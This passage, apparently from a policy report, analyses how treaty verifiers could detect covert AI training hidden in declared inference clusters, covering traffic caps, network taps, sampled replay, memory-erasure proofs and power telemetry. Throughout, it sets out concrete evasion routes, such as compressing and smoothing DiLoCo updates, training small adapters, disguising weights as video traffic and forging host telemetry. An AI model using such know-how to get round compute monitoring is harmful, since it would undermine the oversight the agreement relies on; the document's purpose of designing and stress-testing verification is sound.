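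Evolution strategies also make it easy to send the cluster the hidden model's changes. Scores for variants of the frozen model are useful for only one step, like any other gradient estimate at fixed weights, so the cluster needs the hidden model's updates to keep contributing. Each update is a sum of random changes weighted by their scores, so a cluster with the original weights and the random seeds could rebuild the latest model from the scores. With 30 variants per update, 500 updates require 15,000 scores, or 60 kilobytes.

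The cluster would still have to store the rebuilt model, and writing it over the declared weights would change the hash. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, the combined updates were not low-rank, so storing the difference separately would take about as much memory as the weights themselves, and version (b) should catch something that large. An adapter or a learned prefix would be small, and Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO can train either. If the cluster trained one of these instead, the declared weights would never change, the cluster would run only forward passes, and each update would need only a few bytes of traffic. Version (a) would miss this, and (b) would catch it only by finding what might be less than a megabyte of trained numbers among constantly changing cache data.

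## Which of these routes would limits on network traffic stop?

A full gradient can exceed a terabyte, while a token of text takes about two bytes. A verifier could therefore cap a declared cluster's traffic at roughly the rate text requires. The cap depends only on the amount of data, so inspectors would not have to read the data or know what the chips hold in memory.

### Fast links inside a group, slow links outside

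Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so capping every chip's network traffic would cripple inference. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into "pods" of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so the pods would have to exchange gradients over the slow links. Inspectors could check the cabling through visits and security cameras. They might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter about as fast as a 5G phone could let a pod join a distributed training run.

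Scher and Thiergart based an example on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained largely on pods of 128 chips. Each pod finished a batch every 6.2 seconds and had a gradient of about 810 gigabytes to exchange, which required 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same pod running inference would take in at most about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, per second. To allow for better training methods, they assumed that a cheater could compress gradients by a factor of 100 and exchange them 100 times less often. Training would still require 13.1 megabytes per second, so a cap of 125 kilobytes per second would make such a run about 100 times slower.

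Clymer's cap of 100 kB/s per rack is based on an estimate that Google's chips take in an average of 20 kB/s of text per rack. But that average covers all of Google's AI chips, including any that are training models, so a busy inference rack would need more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip rack running DeepSeek-R1 could need as much as 1.4 MB/s, which is 70 times Google's estimated average. Verifiers would have to work out how much traffic inference racks need before choosing a cap, because a cap that is too low would slow the inference that the agreement is supposed to permit.

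### A prototype with four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A program on each server counted the bytes passing between the two servers and reported every 15 seconds to a database, which could raise an alarm.

The training workloads were fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and training a small Mixtral model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The inference workloads were answering text prompts with Llama 2 70B, generating images with Stable Diffusion XL, and generating five-second videos with Wan2.2. Network traffic during training averaged about 1 GB/s in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others, while traffic during text inference averaged about 10 kB/s.

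They proposed a limit of 1 MB/s and an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. All the inference workloads stayed below 1 MB/s. Images came closest, with peaks of about 700 kB/s at one request every two seconds. A server that sustained that peak for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and set off the alarm, so a busy image service would need a looser hourly limit. Video used less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

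They also tried to evade the alarm with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). In ordinary training on several servers, the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. With DiLoCo, each server trains its own copy for many steps, 500 in this test, and then shares only the total change in its weights, called a pseudogradient. The servers average these changes, update the shared model and resume training from it. This reduced the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the alarm still went off because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s.

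A more careful cheater would smooth out the spikes. At a steady 1 MB/s, sending 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. If the cheater also compressed the pseudogradients by a factor of 100, they could send the remaining 1 gigabyte over an hour without setting off either alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this combination, so their result applies only to basic DiLoCo.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype is easy to deceive. The monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover can falsify the readings. Short bursts between the 15-second samples can go undetected, although the hourly total limits how much data can escape this way. The program also monitored only the main network card and the chips' internal connection, not every port. A physical device could enforce the cap more reliably, and they mention a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that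 uses a separate network processor to limit traffic at each tray of chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also describe a weakness that a better device would not fix. They warn that traffic limits may not work against reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, or adapters, whose gradients are small. They did not test either method.

### How long each kind of output would take to send

Sending R1's full 1.34-terabyte gradient once would take 37 hours at 10 MB/s and over 15 days at 1 MB/s. The same amount of data could hold 670 billion tokens of text, almost 100 times the estimated size of the dataset DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The table gives transfer times for a single pod, using the sizes from earlier sections.

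| What leaves the pod | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1.34 terabytes | 37 hours | 15.5 days | 155 days |
| Gradient compressed 100 times | 13.4 gigabytes | 22 minutes | 3.7 hours | 37 hours |
| Gradient for adapters | 10 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| One layer's activations for 7 billion tokens | 57 terabytes | 66 days | 1.8 years | 18 years |
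| R1's distillation data as text | 14 gigabytes | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours | 39 hours |
| Scores for 500 updates by evolution strategies | 60 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

The compressed gradient is about the same size as the distillation data, but the hidden site needs the data only once and a new gradient for every training step. *Power Lines* implies that training a fairly small model takes at least 5,600 steps. Transfers for that many steps would take 24 years at 100 kB/s and 2.4 years at 1 MB/s. At 10 MB/s they would take only 87 days, so a cap at that level would not stop compressed gradients.

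Using more pods would not solve the problem for gradients. If 1,000 pods each sent a different thousandth of the full gradient at 1 MB/s, the whole gradient would arrive in 22 minutes. But each part would reflect only the examples its pod had processed, so the hidden site would get about as much useful work from 1,000 pods as from one. Text doesn't have this problem, because every pod's answers are useful on their own.

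A cap would therefore do little to stop rollouts or synthetic data. At 400 tokens per second per chip, the rate estimated earlier for R1's long reasoning traces, a rack of 100 chips produces 80 kB/s, just within Clymer's limit. The operator could reduce this by sending only the more useful attempts and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart think that text could probably shrink from 17 bits per token to less than one. A cap could still constrain a rack that produced 10,000 tokens per second per chip, since uncompressed text would then require 2 MB/s, but it would constrain customers' answers just as much.

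Even a traffic cap set at exactly what customers need would not stop an operator from training on their conversations, because the operator can copy each answer after it leaves the cluster.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that if inference to create synthetic data became most of the cost of training, interconnect limits would not prevent that inference. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says synthetic data generation and rollouts are easier to parallelise than pretraining, and expects them to take up much of the computation in very large projects.

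### Limits on incoming traffic

A separate cap on incoming traffic would limit how often a hidden site could send new weights to a generator. At 100 kB/s, a 671-billion-parameter model would take 155 days to arrive, and even one of the 3-gigabyte parts in Clymer's scheme would take over eight hours.

Whether this is slow enough depends on how much staleness the training can tolerate. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, attempts remained useful after 256 updates, which would take half a day to a day at INTELLECT-2's pace. In one day, a pod could receive 8.6 gigabytes at 100 kB/s, 86 at 1 MB/s or 864 at 10 MB/s, enough for models with about 4, 43 or 432 billion parameters at two bytes each. A 1 MB/s cap would allow daily updates of a model the size of INTELLECT-2, but not of a frontier model. Dividing a large model among pods wouldn't help, because each pod needs a full copy and couldn't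 quickly get the missing parts from the others. This is why Clymer's scheme requires a model made of small, independent parts.

Adapters are harder to block. A 10-gigabyte update takes 28 hours to transfer at 100 kB/s, and a smaller adapter takes proportionally less time. The cap would not stop evolution strategies, because the scores a pod needs take up only kilobytes.

An incoming cap is still a useful backup to weight attestation because it works even if inspectors cannot find a second model in memory. The cap would be stronger if the verifier could regularly erase that memory, forcing the operator to restart the upload, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe takes about 24 hours for a GB200 system. The cap would not affect work that needs no new weights, such as scoring attempts or filtering tasks.

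Video input would weaken the cap considerably. Some models need it, for example to control a robot or follow what is happening on a computer screen. If 100 users each streamed video to a pod at 5 megabits per second, an ordinary rate for high definition, the pod would take in 62.5 MB/s. Under a cap that allowed this, an operator could disguise weights as video and send in a 671-billion-parameter model in six hours, or a 10-gigabyte adapter in under three minutes.

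Scher and Thiergart suggest that the restrictions could apply only to models' outputs, so models could still receive images and video but would produce only text. This would protect against exported gradients but leave the incoming path open. They also suggest limiting most pods to text and applying extra oversight to the few that handle larger files, which seems better.

Operators also need a faster way to load approved models, since Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 125 kB/s. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that restores the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a link of 400 gigabits per second can carry 1.34 terabytes in 27 seconds. Unless someone checked the traffic, the operator could bring in the hidden model's latest weights and send out whatever the pod had produced each time the link was restored.

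A separate loading path avoids this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe sending the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which checks that they are allowed and then passes them to the cluster. Clymer proposes a fast channel, exempt from the cap, for models on an approved list. The path should carry data only into the cluster, because loading a model does not require sending anything out.

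### Training over slow connections

The caps work only while training needs far more communication than inference, as it does with the ordinary method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over internet connections with typical upload speeds of about 60 megabits per second. Several groups have since trained large models over the internet with methods that need much less communication.

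*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens in return for rewards. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, almost half the limit in the draft treaty. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most with eight B200 chips. They used a refinement of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, training for 30 steps between exchanges. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the updates 146 times smaller than at full precision. The software recorded what it left out and added most of it to the next round's changes.

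The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023 and is far less capable than current frontier models.

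Each round took 20 minutes of computation and a reported 70 seconds of communication, over connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because with the stated compression each update was about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. The connections were probably faster. The size of the updates is a better guide to how a traffic cap would affect this kind of training.

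At 1 MB/s, sending 2 gigabytes takes 33 minutes. If a server not subject to the cap combined the updates and sent back one of the same size, a run like Covenant-72B would take about 2.7 times as long as it would with instant communication. The slowdown would be greater for larger models. The next table is for a 671-billion-parameter model, whose updates would be 18 gigabytes with the same compression. It assumes that each pod can train a full copy, a step takes 10 seconds, and the pods wait during exchanges.

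| Steps between exchanges | Slowdown at 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as in Covenant-72B | 7 times | 62 times | 613 times |
| 500, as in the prototype's DiLoCo test | 1.4 times | 4.7 times | 38 times |

Scher and Thiergart aimed for a slowdown of about 100 times. The proposed 1 MB/s cap would come fairly close to that if pods had to exchange updates every 30 steps, but would fall far short if they could exchange them only every 500 steps.

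However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift apart during long intervals, so their average becomes a poorer substitute for training them together. In earlier experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, intervals of 500 steps worked well for a model with 150 million parameters but hurt performance at 1.1 billion. A frontier run under a cap would also need far more than Covenant-72B's 20 copies. The figures for 500 steps are therefore probably too favourable to the cheater, at least with current methods.

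Those methods are improving. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor from Google. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Its system splits a model's layers between machines, so the machines have to exchange activations. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a 125 kB/s cap would limit this kind of training to about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with strong compression, compared with 2.6 million for Llama 3.1. Success over ordinary internet connections therefore doesn't show that the approach could work under such a low cap.

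Clymer points to a method that might need even less communication, which is to train separate models on different subjects and merge them later. In one study, each model trained for about 10,000 chip-hours before merging. A rack of 100 chips would take about four days to do that much training. In that time, even a 100 kB/s link could carry 36 gigabytes, enough for a model with 18 billion parameters.

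All these methods change weights on the participating machines, so a declared cluster using them would fail a sound attestation of type (b) even if its traffic stayed below the cap.

Adapters remain a problem if the attestation covers only the declared weight file. Covenant-72B's compression would shrink a 10-gigabyte adapter update to about 140 megabytes, which would take 23 minutes to send at 100 kB/s. If this compression works as well for adapters as it does for full models, several pods could train an adapter together even under the strictest of these caps.

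## Can sampled re-runs and capacity checks show that nothing else was computed?

A traffic cap limits how much data leaves a declared cluster, whatever the data is. A verifier could also check where the data came from by replaying a random sample of the cluster's work on the declared model and comparing the results. This would expose output from any other model. But work that stays inside the cluster leaves nothing to replay, so the verifier would also need to know that the declared work takes up nearly all of the cluster's computing power or memory.

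### One request, from the tap to the replay

Suppose a customer asks the declared model to write a function that returns the median of a list. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The request then passes through a network tap, a device on the cable that hashes all passing traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places the tap between the gateway and the chips. The model's answer passes through the same tap on its way out. The verifier receives only the hashes, and it records when they arrive. The prover must keep the text itself for as long as the agreement requires.

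The prover also supplies a list matching hashes to requests, as suggested in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete scheme. Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick this request. The prover has to bring the prompt and the answer to an isolated replay facility, which checks them against the hashes, runs the declared model on the prompt and compares the new answer with the original. The verifier learns only whether they match. The prover can't prepare for the check because the hashes were fixed before the verifier chose the request.

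The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe also rewrites packet headers and evens out packet timing, since both could carry hidden data. A passive optical splitter lets the prover watch the line that carries the hashes to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is on it. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

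A tap on the outside link makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but does not prevent the work itself, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could train a model entirely inside the cluster, and the tap would record nothing unusual until the weights left. Taps on the internal network would capture the gradients passing between chips. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that existing data centres could add taps at several levels of the network.

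### How many false answers would get through

If the verifier replays each answer with probability p, a false answer escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false answers all escape with probability

(1 − p)^k

At p = 0.001, about 1,000 false answers would get through before the verifier could expect to catch one.

| False answers | Chance that all escape if the verifier replays 1 in 1,000 | If it replays 1 in 100,000 |
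|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 800,000 | Effectively zero | 0.03% |

A thousand answers as long as R1's reasoning traces would total about 9 million tokens, too few to matter much. The last row is the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to distil R1. The verifier would need to replay only one answer in 174,000 to have a 99% chance of catching a false dataset that large.

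Replaying an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the chips can process the finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up at three to five times, so replaying one answer in 1,000 would use about 0.03% of the cluster's compute or less.

Cankaya and colleagues start instead from the share of records that are false. If 0.1% are false, 3,200 random samples have a 96% chance of including at least one, however much traffic there is. Relying on this result could lead a verifier to sample too little, because the hidden site benefits from the number of answers it receives, not their share of the traffic. With a million answers, 0.1% is only 1,000, but with a billion it is a million, enough for a substantial training run. The verifier should therefore keep p constant, so the number of replays has to grow with the traffic.

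These odds are useful against a prover that has to keep appearing compliant, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. A state that had to pass off hundreds of thousands of false answers would need to avoid detection on every one. But a mismatch can also come from a flipped bit or a bug in the replay software. If a verifier replayed 10,000 answers a day and one honest answer in 100,000 failed, it would get a false alarm every ten days on average. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Without a procedure, a cheater could blame every failure on a malfunction, and the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every failure as a violation.

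### How closely a replay can match

The formula assumes that a replay always detects a false answer. This is difficult because an honest answer can also differ from its replay. Chips round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends partly on how many requests the chip is handling at once. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the model Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

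The software also normally picks tokens partly at random, so a replay is useful only if both runs use the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, fixes the seed that generates those numbers. The software gives each possible token a score ℓ, adds random noise z multiplied by a temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total, ℓ + Tz.

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the scores could be 5.00 for Canberra, 2.58 for Sydney and 1.19 for Melbourne. If T is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.30, 1.90 and −0.40, the totals are 5.30, 4.48 and 0.79, so the model writes "Canberra". A rounding difference of 0.01 in the replay would not change the choice. If someone claimed that the model wrote "Sydney", the total for that token would be 0.82 below the top total. Token-DiFR measures this gap for every token and averages the results over many tokens.

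More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method could also detect whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits per number, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens, the AUC was above 0.999, meaning a randomly chosen batch from the compressed model almost always looked more suspicious than one from the declared model. Subtler changes were harder to detect on mixed hardware. When honest runs of Qwen3-30B used both A100 and H200 chips, variation between the chips partly hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Output from a model with substantially different weights should be much easier to detect, but a slightly updated copy of the declared model would be harder.

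Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of a model's activations, which detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But such a fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, which someone could have written by other means and run through the model afterwards. For a treaty, the replay also has to check how the software picked each token.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about how the computation was run. Repeated runs matched in every bit if they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model among chips and number of simultaneous requests. Two cards of the same type gave identical results even at different cloud companies. The only true randomness came from a few routines for compressed weights,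 in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Another routine for the same format did not have this problem.

Most of these conditions stay the same throughout a deployment. The number of simultaneous requests changes constantly, but the prover can log it as one extra integer per forward pass. Earlier work made results independent of this number but reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports a version for its V4 models with minimal overhead.

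The verifier may not need the same type of chip. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 chips. Most tests emulated single blocks of Qwen 3 4B, but the program also reproduced a forward pass through the whole model. A 4-billion-parameter model is small, and a frontier model spread over dozens of chips has more places where an unrecorded setting could prevent an exact match. Still, if a replay should agree in every bit, the verifier no longer has to decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

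Even then, the checks would leave gaps. Prompts can contain anything, so replaying a request cannot show that its content is harmless, and Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict what requests contain. Replay also cannot reproduce metadata such as chip temperatures, so they would rely on rules limiting how much of it a cluster may send.

### Who would see the secrets

A replay needs the declared weights, the inference software and the customers' text, none of which a state would willingly show a rival. The options for running the replay differ in who has to trust whom.

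| How the check works | What the verifier relies on | What the prover relies on | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on the verifier's machines | Its own machines | The isolation of the facility | Weights, software and customers' text |
| Replay on the prover's machines | Hashes and limits on the size of each job | Its own machines | Very little |
| Replay on machines from several makers, with cross-checks | At least one honest machine, and the isolation | The isolation, and strict control over what the facility reports | The agreed result, or more if the isolation fails |
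| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | The mathematics and the software that writes it | Very little |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* favors the third option for now. Confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even encrypted. The draft's goals also include a system that operators could add to existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of that hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

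A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the secret data involved. The prover could hash its weights once and then prove that an answer came from the model with that hash. The difficulty is that these proofs take a long time to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove one token from LLaMA-2-7B. Another takes 986 seconds to commit to a forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove it, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes existing overheads as prohibitive and proposes a lighter kind of proof.

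Sampling reduces the proving work, because the prover has to prove only the tokens that the verifier picks. At 2,646 seconds per token, ten machines could prove about 330 tokens a day. If 1,000 chips each generate 400 tokens per second, that is roughly one token in every 100 million. A false dataset of 7 billion tokens would still contain about 70 of the sampled tokens. This estimate is too favourable, since declared models would be much larger than LLaMA-2-7B and a proof for one token may also have to cover all the text before it. But it suggests that proofs could become useful well before it is practical to prove every answer.

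In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) say they think the overhead could fall to single-digit percentages, with a proof of concept in about 36 months. They discuss proofs of training, which would suit an agreement that allows some training within limits.

### Accounting for compute and memory

Taps and replay cover what enters and leaves the cluster. In compute accounting, which covers the hardware in between, the verifier estimates how much computing the declared requests needed, for instance by timing the replays, and compares this with how much the chips could have done.

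A cluster of 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier estimates from replays that the day's requests needed 22,000, declared work explains 92% of the capacity and leaves the equivalent of about 80 chips unexplained. Those chips could have been doing hidden work or sitting idle because demand was low. The verifier also needs to know how efficient the prover's software is. If that software can finish the requests in 20% less time than the verifier thinks possible, a cluster that appears fully used will have a fifth of its capacity free.

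An honest operator could close the gap by switching chips off under supervision, or by filling quiet hours with more declared inference. The second option is awkward for the treaty because the obvious filler is a large batch job, such as writing maths solutions or rewriting documents, and an operator would make synthetic training data the same way.

Memory is easier to measure because the verifier can ask for its contents. A rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of fast memory. The declared weights and the cache take up part of it, and the verifier can have the prover fill the rest with known random data. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline too short for the prover to fetch them from elsewhere or recalculate them. If a share f of the memory holds something else, the probability that n requests all miss it is (1 − f)^n. About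 57,500 requests would have a 95% chance of hitting one gigabyte, or 0.005% of the rack's memory.

The cache complicates this because it changes with every token. But its contents depend only on the weights and the text, so an exact replay could also reproduce what it should contain. Some of the values Cankaya compared were key vectors, which are part of the cache.

### Wiping everything

Wiping all of the cluster's memory and reloading only approved software and weights would erase any second model, adapter or optimiser state that the other checks had missed. Amodo Design tested this with a "proof of secure erasure". The prover fills its memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate, and the verifier asks for a random selection of them. A prover that had kept other data in memory would be missing some of the numbers and could not recalculate them in time.

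To make the numbers slow to calculate, each depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

Here H is a hash function, p₁ to p_k are earlier positions, and ‖ means joining the values. The wipe is secure if rebuilding a missing number takes more hashes than a cheater can compute before the deadline. The test processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within an assumed one-millisecond deadline. Amodo Design therefore built the chain so that rebuilding a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes.

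Most of the numbers the prover calculates are intermediate values that it then discards. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single structure would have taken 61 hours, so Amodo Design split the memory into chunks and filled them in parallel. After correcting an error in its first analysis, it estimates that wiping the fast memory and ordinary RAM of one GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes.

Disks are much slower. The drive in the test was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second over the full terabyte. The 24-hour figure for a GB200 system is extrapolated from this one drive's result to 15 terabytes. Writing to several drives at once might be faster.

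Amodo Design expects that less than one gibibyte would remain unwiped if the machine ran a stripped-down operating system. That estimate may be too low for disks, which contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach. One outside reading of Amodo Design's inventory put the unwiped total at over 100 terabytes for a full rack, enough for about 75 copies of a 671-billion-parameter model. Moving the disks out of the racks would avoid the delay and the unwiped storage, and Amodo Design is looking into such layouts.

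### Clymer's thresholds

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer sets three thresholds for these checks: declared work accounts for more than 95% of the compute or memory, verifiers wipe memory every few minutes, or replay leaves a slack of less than 0.01% of output. Meeting any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms impractical. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, or less if AI did much of the research. All three thresholds target a cluster that secretly runs the model being trained.

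Clymer chose 95% on the assumption that a state might hide about 5% of its chips anyway, and that another 5% inside declared clusters would therefore add little. By the formula used earlier, those extra chips could still nearly double the pace of the hidden run. The table assumes that generation is 80% of the work and that nothing stops the secret attempts from reaching the hidden site.

| Hidden share of compute | Gain if 5% of declared compute is unexplained | Gain if 1% is unexplained |
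|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The fewer chips a state can hide, the more exact the accounting has to be. If a state hides 1.5% of its chips, leaving 5% of capacity unexplained gives the hidden site most of the help it could use.

How often memory must be wiped depends on how long a 3-gigabyte part of a new model takes to arrive, which is about eight hours at 100 kB/s. Wiping memory every few minutes would always interrupt the transfer. A wipe that takes 43 minutes cannot be done that often, but less frequent wipes may be enough.

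| Running time between wipes | Data that can arrive at 100 kB/s | Time lost to 43-minute wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 megabytes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 360 megabytes | 42% |
| 8 hours | 2.9 gigabytes | 8% |
| 24 hours | 8.6 gigabytes | 3% |

Wiping every eight hours would be just frequent enough to prevent the 3-gigabyte upload, and would take up 8% of the cluster's time. It would not keep out a small adapter. Blocking uploads as small as a few megabytes would require each wipe to finish in seconds.

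The third threshold concerns how much data could leave the cluster without matching the declared model. With each rack capped at 100 kB/s, the 1% slack in the prototypes Clymer describes would let out 86 megabytes per rack per day. At 0.01%, it would be 0.86 megabytes, or about 50 long reasoning traces. A cluster of 950 racks could still send out roughly 47,000 traces a day, while INTELLECT-2 generated about 270,000 attempts a day. A frontier run would need far more, so the threshold seems sensible, but a verifier should also set an absolute limit for the whole cluster.

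When the essay first appeared, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds and was unsure whether anyone could build one at short notice. But a later note described proof of memory and replay as "probably workable" and predicted prototypes of some of the measures within months. Cankaya's exact replays support that view for the third threshold. In mid-2026, Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

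### Splitting the work into small, separate jobs

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues propose a way for a verifier to tell whether a prover's software trains a model without seeing the software. They argue that inference naturally has a property they call compartmentalisation, and that frontier training cannot have it. A workload is compartmentalised if it splits into separate jobs, each with limited input, output and computation. Each job may also use a fixed set of files, such as the declared weights, to which the prover has committed beforehand.

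This could work because, apart from the fixed files, inference needs far less input than training. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the answer depends on nothing else except the fixed files. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on all 2 terabytes of them, a million times the size of that prompt. The prover could try to declare each training step as a separate job, but every step starts from the weights and optimiser state left by the previous one. For a 671-billion-parameter model, these total 10.7 terabytes, about five million times the size of the prompt, and they cannot count as fixed files because they change at every step.

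Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks during a frontier training run, even if it used training algorithms designed to evade them. Their argument does not rule out smaller training jobs. The learned prompt described earlier takes up 819 kilobytes, so a job that adjusted it could fit within limits high enough to allow long documents.

Rollouts from a frozen model would pass these checks. Each attempt starts from a task of perhaps a few kilobytes, uses the fixed weights and produces about 18 kilobytes of text. No attempt depends on another, so 800,000 attempts are 800,000 small, separate jobs. Synthetic data passes for the same reason. The sequence of weight updates can't be split this way, but it takes place at the hidden site. An operator who tried to keep the generator up to date would fail the checks, because the new weights would count as input and exceed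 the limit.

The other checks divide the routes in much the same way.

| Work on the declared cluster | Replay of samples | Compute and memory accounting | Compartmentalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by a newer or undeclared model | Exposed | Exposed if above the margin of error | Exposed |
| Gradients from a backward pass | Exposed | Exposed if above the margin of error | Exposed for full-size models |
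| Training an adapter or learned prompt | Exposed if anything from it leaves | Easily missed if small | Small ones may pass |
| Attempts by the frozen declared model | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Synthetic data from the declared model | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Scoring, filtering and simulated users | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Whether a re-run would catch activations or full token probabilities leaving the cluster depends on which outputs the operator has declared. If the approved software returns only text, a re-run would expose anything else that was sent out. Some commercial services also return token probabilities, and if the approved software does this, the probabilities would pass the check too.

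Better replay would not reveal whether honest output is being used to train a model elsewhere. Even if the verifier replayed every answer and all of them matched bit for bit, this would confirm only that the declared model had written them, which would guarantee to a hidden site training on those answers that its data was genuine.

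## Can power use and chip telemetry tell these workloads apart?

Replay requires the prover to keep records and bring samples to a shared facility. Physical sensors require less cooperation, because a verifier can clamp one around a power cable without access to weights, software or customers' text. Experiments in 2026 showed that such sensors can recognise training on a single chip very reliably. But the training in those experiments included the optimiser step, which a cluster that only supports training at a hidden site never runs.

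### What a sensor can pick up

Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports a chip's own measurements of its power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and how busy it is. Reading these counters doesn't slow the chip down, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. It suggests sending the chip timed puzzles instead, since a chip that is busy with other work will answer late. This could show how busy a chip is, but not what it is doing.

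An external probe can measure power without relying on the operator's software. A Rogowski coil, which clips around a cable, detects the current's magnetic field and can support millions of readings per second. A meter on a building's supply is easier to install, but it combines the signals of thousands of chips. Total power draw alone provides little information. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which does not stand out from that of other facilities of that size. Moment-to-moment changes in power are more informative.

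Training usually needs more memory than inference. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, it needs about eight times as much, not counting activations or the cache. However, inference software often reserves spare memory for its cache, so full memory isn't proof of training.

Training on many chips also makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle, about once a second. The chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients. Inference requests start and finish at different times, so a busy service usually has no such cycle.

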